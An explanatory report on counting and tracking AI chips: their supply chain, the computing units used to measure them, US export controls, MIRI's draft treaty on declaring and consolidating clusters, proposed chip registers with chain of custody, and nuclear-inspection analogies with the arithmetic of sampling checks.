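# Accounting for AI chips: declarations, registers, tracking and the compute that escapes the count

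## AI chips, how they are sold and how computing power is measured

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. AMD, Google and Amazon design similar chips, and in China Huawei sells its Ascend chips. Accounting for AI chips means recording how many exist, where they are and who controls them. Governments that want to limit or monitor large-scale AI need this record because chips are the part of AI that they can most easily count. Haydn Belfield, who co-led a report on the subject from three Cambridge University institutes, says in The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) that data and algorithms are intangible and hard to control, while hardware is visible, countable and made in very few factories.

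A single chip would take far too long to train a large model. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 7,900 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, while 25,000 of them, working together without further losses, would need a little under four months. The chips would have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers network them into a cluster, a set of AI chips that can work on one task. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips, but they need not all be in one place.

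### From the design file to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and sends each layout, as a computer file, to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, so both companies have a record of what the chip is. A manufacturer may know much less about a chip from a less familiar customer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its guide to the October 2023 export rules that foundries (the plants that do this contract work) lack the technology to screen an incoming file for the chip's performance, and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has tried to strengthen this step. Since October 2023, foundries have had to investigate further when a design combines more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory.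 Under a later rule, advanced logic chips are presumed to be restricted data-centre chips if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed the ways in which foundries and packaging firms can rebut that presumption.

TSMC then prints the design onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. Its order book therefore covers nearly every leading AI chip from the start, along with many other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia,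 AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Chips for phones, personal computers and networking equipment compete for the same wafers, so a count of wafers is a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

Memory and packaging are better places to count. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor and feed it data at high speed. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce it at scale. TSMC joins the stacks to the processor on a thin layer of silicon, a process it calls CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, manufacturers produce this memory and packaging almost exclusively for AI. The four US designers take roughly 80 to 85 per cent of the packaging. A drawback of counting memory is that buyers can store it, so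 a stack may go into a chip a year later, or never. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, ahead of new US restrictions.

A chip also gets its final performance rating at packaging. CSET explains that a package holding several dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) is faster than any one of them, while a single die may lose some speed during testing and packaging. Anyone who starts a record at the wafer will have to correct it after packaging.

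Finished chips can then sit in stock before they are sold. Nvidia and AMD carry them as inventory in their own accounts, but Google and Amazon do not, because their manufacturing partners hold the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* has to allow for this difference when it works out how many chips each company has had made. Production and sales figures can differ by all of this inventory, plus the half-built chips still in the factory.

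Up to this point a handful of companies hold all the records, which is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips could be tracked from the factory. After that, the records are spread across more companies. Server makers mount the chips in complete machines. According to Penchan, a personal website for investors and not a strong source, contract manufacturers in Taiwan do most of the assembly of Nvidia's servers and racks; Supermicro, Dell and Asus are among the brands under which servers reach buyers. Some servers go straight to a large cloud company, while others pass through a distributor, a reseller or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Each seller names the next buyer on its invoices but doesn't have to name the final one.

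Exporting chips creates further records. An exporter in the United States reports shipments electronically and keeps its paperwork for five years. For licensed sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires much more. An applicant must supply the number of units already shipped to customers in the United States, a list of remote users connected to China and certain other countries, and a description of the buyer's physical security and customer checks. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export. All of this describes the chip at the time of export, and the laboratory does not inspect it afterwards.

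The operator of a data centre knows which chips it has installed, and sometimes the chip designer does too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports of a $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. It also cites the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Reporters could see the gap of about 50,000 only because an import record and a physical count existed for the same buyer, and for most buyers the two are not both public.

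### Units: FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware that does it. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that an agreement could set its limit in either unit. A limit in FLOP applies to a training run, and even a slow cluster can reach it given enough time. A limit in FLOP/s applies to the machines themselves, so it is the one that a count of chips can check.

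US export rules use a third unit, total processing performance (TPP). Chips can work on numbers of different lengths, and they work faster on short ones, so a bare figure for operations per second means little without the length. TPP corrects for this:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The calculation covers every bit length the chip supports and takes the highest result. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the product is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch, that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each. Sellers cannot get under a threshold by putting several weak chips on one circuit board, because the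 rules add up the TPP of all the chips on the board.

To compare stocks of different chips, researchers prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI bases its conversions on 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, or a little under a third of an H100 each. An A100 has just under 5,000 TPP, barely above the 4,800 threshold BIS set in 2022. The 50,000 processors in the Megaspeed gap, most of them the newer B200 model, equal about 111,000 H100e. The figures in two reports on the same missing chips can therefore differ by a factor of two if one counts processors and the other counts H100e.

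None of these units captures everything that makes a chip useful. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which matters a great deal for running models. BIS evidently recognizes this, since its January 2026 rule sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000). H100e is good enough for estimating the size of a stockpile but is a weaker guide to what the owner can do with the chips.

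A site's electricity supply gives an even rougher measure of its computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100e, or 1 kilowatt each. With a generous allowance for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100 is a sensible range for a whole site, so a 15-megawatt site might hold 10,000 H100s or 15,000. Newer chips do more work per watt; CSET notes that more advanced designs and manufacturing processes usually improve energy efficiency. An inspector who works from a site's power supply will therefore underestimate its computing power if they assume it uses H100s when it has newer chips.

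### US export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, on the ground that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military. The rule covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed models for China with slower links. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links, added one for performance per unit of chip area, and extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, partly to stop chips reaching China through them. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that complied. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President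 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS moved from presuming denial to judging such applications case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Most evidence about missing chips concerns China because breaches of these controls lead to indictments and newspaper investigations, while moving a chip quietly from Texas to Ohio breaks no law.

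### How many, where, and in whose hands

Accounting for AI chips requires finding out how many exist, where they are and who uses them. Knowing one of these may not help in finding out the others.

The number of AI chips in existence can be estimated mostly from production, for which the evidence is fairly strong. Epoch AI can check its production estimates for the four US designers against the world supply of parts. For 2025, it puts the probability that those estimates exceed the available packaging at about zero, and the probability that they exceed the available memory at around 5 per cent. The estimates leave out the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, whose output matters a good deal when counting China's chips. Production figures also can't show how many older chips have stopped working.

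Locating chips depends on records made after they leave the factory. These are much sparser than factory records, and even honest ones can mislead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Someone using only export figures could easily have placed them in Chinese data centres.

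A chip's location does not show who is using it, because its owner can rent it to a customer anywhere with a network connection. A chip may be exactly where the register lists it, in Malaysia for example, while a company in Shenzhen uses it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent time on them in Southeast Asia, where data centres were built to meet the demand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that renting abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If that forecast was roughly right, even a perfect register of locations would have missed the larger of the two channels.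 Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

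## The case for declaring every sizeable cluster and moving chips to monitored sites

The most demanding remedy for scattered records is to make every country list its clusters, gather the chips into a limited number of buildings and let foreign inspectors in. Inspectors on site can count the chips and check what they are doing, which nobody can do from a register of locations. The fullest version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers have long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI, for decades if necessary.

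Their main tool is a cap on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Nobody can enforce such a cap on machines they don't know about, so Article V, "Chip Consolidation", sets out how governments would find, list and gather their chips. The article is relevant even to readers who don't share MIRI's fears, because a milder agreement with a higher cap would need much the same count of chips.

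### Why existing chips have to be on the list

Scher and colleagues argue for tracking existing AI chips as well as new ones. In their view, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even though manufacturers are adding new ones so quickly that today's chips will soon be a small share of the world's stock.

A country that owned a million H100-equivalents and declared 99 per cent of them would have 10,000 left undeclared. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. They would be just as useful if the declared stock doubled the following year.

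Voluntary declarations would be easier to negotiate, but some owners would refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues also expect each of the two main governments to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they think this suspicion could cause the agreement to collapse. Adding monitoring devices or software to chips already in use would not solve the problem, because engineers would first have to find the chips. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could also decline to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

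### What Article V would require

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count, even with no cable between them. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but a university department or a medium-sized company easily might. One of the newer B200 chips is equivalent to a little more than two H100s, so a single eight-chip B200 server exceeds the threshold.

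Each government would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate and inventory these clusters and consolidate them in facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, which would serve as the treaty's inspectorate and secretariat. By the same deadline, the government would submit a register with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep smaller groups of chips where they are, but could not split up a large cluster or rotate chips among sites to stay under the limit. Governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone was buying enough loose chips to build a new cluster.

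Under consolidation, the largest operators could keep their data centres where they are and under private ownership, and inspectors would visit them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the US government had to seize chips, it might rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

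The draft also limits the number and kind of sites. A country could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could cover, and the technical body could order it to consolidate further. Every cluster might, for instance, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Operators should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, since a mixed site makes it harder to tell what the AI chips are doing. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites for a similar reason. But data centres often mix the two today, and Scher and colleagues accept that separating them might not be worth the trouble.

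Any later transfer of chips, even within one country, would require at least 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and report it as soon as practical. Broken chips would stay in the records until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

Domestic authorities would do most of the searching during the first 120 days. Foreign inspectors would accompany them, check the machines against the paperwork and, where necessary, ask for a record of everyone who had held the chips. After that, Article VII of the draft provides for continuous monitoring at the declared sites, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If the technical body still couldn't tell whether the chips were doing something forbidden,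 the operator would have to switch them off. Foreign customers could still rent chips remotely, but inspectors would be monitoring the machines that did the work.

The timetable looks very tight. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but might have to build more space before they could move the small clusters in. The register is not due until day 120, so the technical body could spend the busiest months approving transfers of chips not yet on any list. A staged version would start with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, cover those above 10,000 in the next 30, and then move on to smaller ones. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

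### Why chips would have to move as well

The argument for moving chips depends on how poor their security is today. If a chip could reliably report its location and activity, and others could shut it down remotely, its owner could keep it anywhere. Scher and colleagues believe that owners could get around remote monitoring on current hardware. They draw on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimates that engineers would need two to five years to develop ideal protections against a capable state that would face major consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Manufacturers would then have to build these protections into new chips or retrofit old ones. Scher and colleagues think a retrofit could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Until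 then, they see destroying the existing stock as the only feasible alternative to consolidation.

If they are right, the case for moving chips is temporary. Secure hardware might one day make it safe to leave a small cluster with its owner, but the owner would still have to declare it so that someone could find and retrofit it.

Consolidation is also meant to make it harder for a government to abandon the agreement and build a forbidden system before others can react. Chips at a few known sites are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Article XII of the draft allows cyberattacks and military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues hope that a credible threat of such action will deter cheating.

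The same threat gives governments a reason to keep some chips off the register. A complete list of clusters is also a list of targets, and the technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. The parties to START I accepted similar exposure when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons, but each side received the same from the other. Under the MIRI draft, India or France would hand its full register to two more powerful states without an equal right to see theirs.

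### Finding clusters that owners do not declare

If reporting were a legal duty, companies that intend to obey the law would declare their chips. To find the others, domestic authorities could collect sales records and financial information from chip distributors and compare them with the declarations. Inspectors could then visit a company that had bought forty H100s and reported none. If chips have been resold, though, the invoices may not lead to the current owner. The authorities could also interview technicians who specialise in building data centres, and open an ordinary criminal investigation where they suspected smuggling or concealment. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to know about most large data centres already, and think they could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

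All this assumes that the government wants to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, the draft relies heavily on whistleblowers. Employees, contractors, suppliers and officials could report concealed chips through confidential channels, anonymously if they wished. Governments would have to protect them and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could lawfully stop them from reporting. This is a sensible addition, because a secret cluster needs electricians, network engineers and people to deliver the equipment, and Scher and colleagues point out that existing nuclear safeguards provide no such protection. Still, a government willing to hide a data centre from its treaty partners is unlikely to respect a rule against punishing informants, and asylum would help only those who could leave the country.

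The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another country finds suspicious. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The procedure for starting these inspections has a serious weakness. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Such a veto would look suspicious and might lead to sanctions, but it would still keep the inspectors out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even under that rule, no member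 asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

### What the plan would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. Most of these drawbacks follow from the cap on training, however, and a government could require owners to declare their chips without adopting the cap. Declaration and consolidation have smaller drawbacks. Some owners would have to move their machines, everyone with a covered cluster would have to accept monitoring, and confidential information might leak.

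Military and intelligence agencies would worry most about leaks, since many of their data centres probably exceed 16 H100-equivalents even if they have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at these sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might consider this unfair. This arrangement would also reduce access to the sites where a state could most easily run a secret project.

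They also concede that authoritarian governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control sensitive exports, and that narrow powers and multilateral oversight would reduce the scope for abuse. This comparison of dangers will persuade readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but those who doubt that it is coming would have to accept a definite increase in state power to prevent a concentration of private power that may never happen.

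Finally, Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### The first declaration

Inspectors can compare each update to a register with the previous version, but they have no earlier version to compare the first declaration with. Visiting the listed sites lets them confirm that the listed chips are there, but they learn very little about chips anywhere else. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and completeness is much harder to establish. Completeness also matters a great deal here, given what the 10,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example could do in three days.

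Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Its members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. This is good evidence that states will sometimes declare things they would rather keep secret, but a count of declared facilities can't show how many were not declared. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors were still finding gaps in that declaration ten years later.

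North Korea's nuclear programme, which Scher and colleagues mention only in passing, is a closer test. In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first inventory of nuclear material and claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated several operations over a longer period. American satellite photographs also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It put off leaving for a decade, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

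The inspectors discovered in less than a year that the declaration was false. They never got the access they needed to work out how much plutonium was missing, and no inspection clause could have forced a government to let them in when it preferred to leave the treaty.

Undeclared chips would be harder to detect than undeclared plutonium in one respect. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate from a small sample when someone separated it. An H100 in an undeclared warehouse leaves no trace in the declared data centre across town. But it probably appears in the records of TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia, which a country that only buys its chips cannot alter. Other governments could use these records to estimate how many chips that country should have before they read its declaration. North Korea made its own plutonium, so the IAEA had no outside supplier's records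 to check.

South Africa's case shows the value of good records. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear weapons. Inspectors checked its first inventory by using years of operating records to work out how much its enrichment plants had produced. This took about two years, even though the government had decided to cooperate and there were only a handful of sites to examine. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for many more sites, in countries that may not cooperate.

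Even excellent production records would not rule out a hidden reserve. Some chips are smuggled to their final owners, others have stopped working, and Huawei designs and sells its chips in China, where foreign inspectors would depend on Chinese records. An outside estimate would have to be accurate to within 1 per cent to rule out the 1 per cent reserve in the earlier example, and published estimates of chip stocks are far less precise. A first declaration could probably account for the largest data centres and law-abiding owners, but it could not show that an uncooperative state had kept nothing back.

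Governments would also have time to conceal or split clusters before the treaty took effect and banned this, since negotiations might take years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start preparing now by, for example, tracking AI chips, sharing the locations of large data centres and refraining from building covert ones. These may be the most useful proposals in the plan, because inspectors could check the first declaration against the earlier records. Records made before anyone has a treaty to evade are more trustworthy than a list drawn up afterwards.

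### Whether any government supports chip declarations

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. According to the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither statement contains a commitment to declare chips. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might agree to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

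The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November did not bring declarations any closer. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trump spoke against global rules for AI while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The main AI result Bessent described the next day was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said the United States was tightening its limits on chips and remote access. Washington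 is trying to restrict China's supply of chips, and neither government has used the dialogue to endorse a joint count of them.

The United States briefly had a domestic reporting requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That threshold is roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 6,000 times the threshold in the MIRI draft. The reports were to go only to the US government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

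## The case for a register that follows chips from the factory

Owners would find a chip register much easier to accept than consolidation. The manufacturer would enter every AI chip in a central record, each seller would report the next owner, and the chip could stay wherever its owner wanted it. Officials would know who held each chip and where, and could check the record by inspecting a few chips at random. A government that wanted to limit training would still need other ways to check what the chips were doing.

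An early version of the idea was part of a plan to monitor training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save traces of the models they were training, and that inspectors read these logs on a random sample of chips. An owner could defeat this plan by buying chips secretly, so Shavit added a "chip owner directory" covering data-centre chips. Later authors have also wanted a register for other reasons, chiefly to enforce export controls.

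The register would exclude gaming cards and ordinary computers. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips by number, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Shavit would also exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

### From the factory to the owner

Shavit's record begins at the factory. Efficient AI chips need features of 14 nanometres or smaller, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips. The plants that cut and package the wafers are less concentrated, so Shavit wanted secure and verifiable transport at each step. If a wafer or a die went missing, the last company to hold it would be responsible. Once a finished chip reached its owner, the directory would link the chip's unique number to that owner, who would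 have to report any later sale or damage.

Manufacturers often already burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read electronically or on the chip itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to an international registry, with a physical identifier on each chip to guard against untraced "ghost chips". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic identifier, either in the hardware or linked to the firmware. Copying a secret key out of a chip is much harder than moving a label from one server to another.

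The duty to report transfers would change who is accountable for a missing chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are currently not liable for what happens to their chips after a distributor or reseller sells them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, but there are many sellers further down the chain. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply numerous small resellers around the world.

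Under a chain of custody, a continuous record of who has held each chip, a reseller would remain responsible for a chip until the register showed a new owner. Belfield argues that this would give every company in the chain a strong reason to detect and discourage diversion. This may be the most useful feature of a register, because it would influence sellers even if inspectors visited very few sites. It would work badly against a shell company that buys one large batch, passes it on and dissolves, because that company has little to lose.

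*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a register of owners and locations its highest feasibility rating and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material and also considers it feasible in the near term. These judgements seem right for a chip's first sale but too optimistic for later sales.

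Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, studied a possible US register before the 2024 election. It argued that Washington could register new chips by dealing with two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market. But Washington had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. It would have to drastically expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that much American surveillance, and doubted that BIS had enough money to run the system.

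### Who would join

Belfield tries to answer the objection about foreign sales by giving other countries a reason to take part. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. A country that stayed out would lose its supply. Belfield thinks this would hurt, because chips go out of date so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

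The agreement would develop in four phases. The United States and its allies would first number the chips and set up the register. They would then add the chain of custody and random audits, and later require security features in the hardware, possibly including remote location checks. They would not withhold chips from countries that had not joined the wider safety regime until the last phase.

Belfield says the register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would cover most advanced chips at manufacture and many of the largest buyers. AMD is not on the list, so TSMC would report making AMD's chips but nobody would have to report selling them. The list also leaves out resellers and neoclouds, where a chain of custody is most likely to break. Six companies would be enough for a pilot, but not for a system meant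 to catch smugglers.

Belfield concedes that his agreement would divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. The agreement would also encourage countries to smuggle chips or make their own, and China might see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, while his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in.

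Al Ramiah and colleagues want a register to support a more drastic measure, a "pause button" that would let governments halt large training runs everywhere. They mainly add detail on enforcement. Factories would report their output and sales to one registry, and a separate record would track each chip afterwards. Inspectors would compare factories' production logs with customs documents and large users' records. Customs officers could seize unregistered chips. Companies that misreported might be fined, lose the right to export, or be cut off from chip-design software and firmware updates.

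Comparing records from different companies is sensible, because a cheat would have to make several sets of books agree, including some kept by others. The penalties are less convincing, because they work best on companies that need something from the members, and a smuggler who has already sold the chips may not need firmware updates.

### The chip account

Inspectors can put these comparisons into one calculation, much like the one that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. For a country over a year:

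Book total = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Chips unaccounted for = book total − physical count

Suppose a country without chip factories has 40,000 registered chips on 1 January. During the year it imports 15,000, exports 4,000 and retires 1,000. The book total is 40,000 + 15,000 − 4,000 − 1,000 = 50,000. At year's end inspectors visit every registered site and count 49,000 chips, so 1,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the book total, are unaccounted for. If they are working H100s, they could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft in about a month.

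A gap like this may have innocent causes. Inspectors might trace 400 of the chips to a customs warehouse and find that owners had sent another 250 back to Nvidia under warranty without reporting an export. That would leave 350 to investigate. Serial numbers make this work much easier, because they show which chips are missing and which company last held each one.

Serial numbers also expose errors that cancel out. If one company secretly sold 1,000 chips abroad while another smuggled in 1,000 and installed them at a registered site, the national book total would still match the physical count. A list of serial numbers would show 1,000 chips missing and 1,000 that nobody had registered. But if the smuggled chips went to an undeclared building, they would appear in neither total, and inspectors would find only that the first 1,000 were missing.

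A dishonest government or company could try to falsify any line of the account. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors might catch each attempt. He aims to show that inspectors could do most of the verification with methods already familiar from nuclear inspections, not to recommend the whole system as policy.

A factory could report fewer chips than it made. Baker suggests putting instruments on its machines, checking how much raw material it buys and monitoring what leaves through its gates. Someone could divert chips in transit, so he would put cameras on shipments and satellite trackers on vehicles. Someone could also keep chips they claimed to have destroyed, so inspectors would watch the destruction.

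For the physical count, inspectors would pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. An operator might say the chips had just left for another site. Baker would deal with this excuse by requiring owners to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on.

Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, its standard inspection arrangement for states without nuclear weapons. Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so but never carried them out. The failures he describes involved sites that states had not declared, and inspectors usually learned of these from intelligence agencies. A good chip register would probably have the same effect. Owners would hesitate to remove chips that inspectors might ask to see, and anyone determined to cheat would look for chips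 that had never been registered.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample from the register instead of counting all 50,000. If 2 per cent are missing, a chip picked at random has a 98 per cent chance of being where it should be. The chance that 150 such chips are all in place is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent, so checking 150 chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

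Baker gives a general formula for a single round of checks. If M of the N registered chips are missing and the inspectors want to find at least one gap with probability p, they must check n chips:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

With M/N at 0.02 and p at 0.95, n is 149. For a given p, n depends only on the missing share, so about 150 checks would also be enough for a stock of 5 million chips if 2 per cent of them, or 100,000, were missing. But to have the same chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing from that stock, inspectors would have to check about 15,000 chips.

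Even so, the work looks manageable. Baker assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips, which he deliberately set far too high, and a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation. He estimated that nuclear inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year during inventories.

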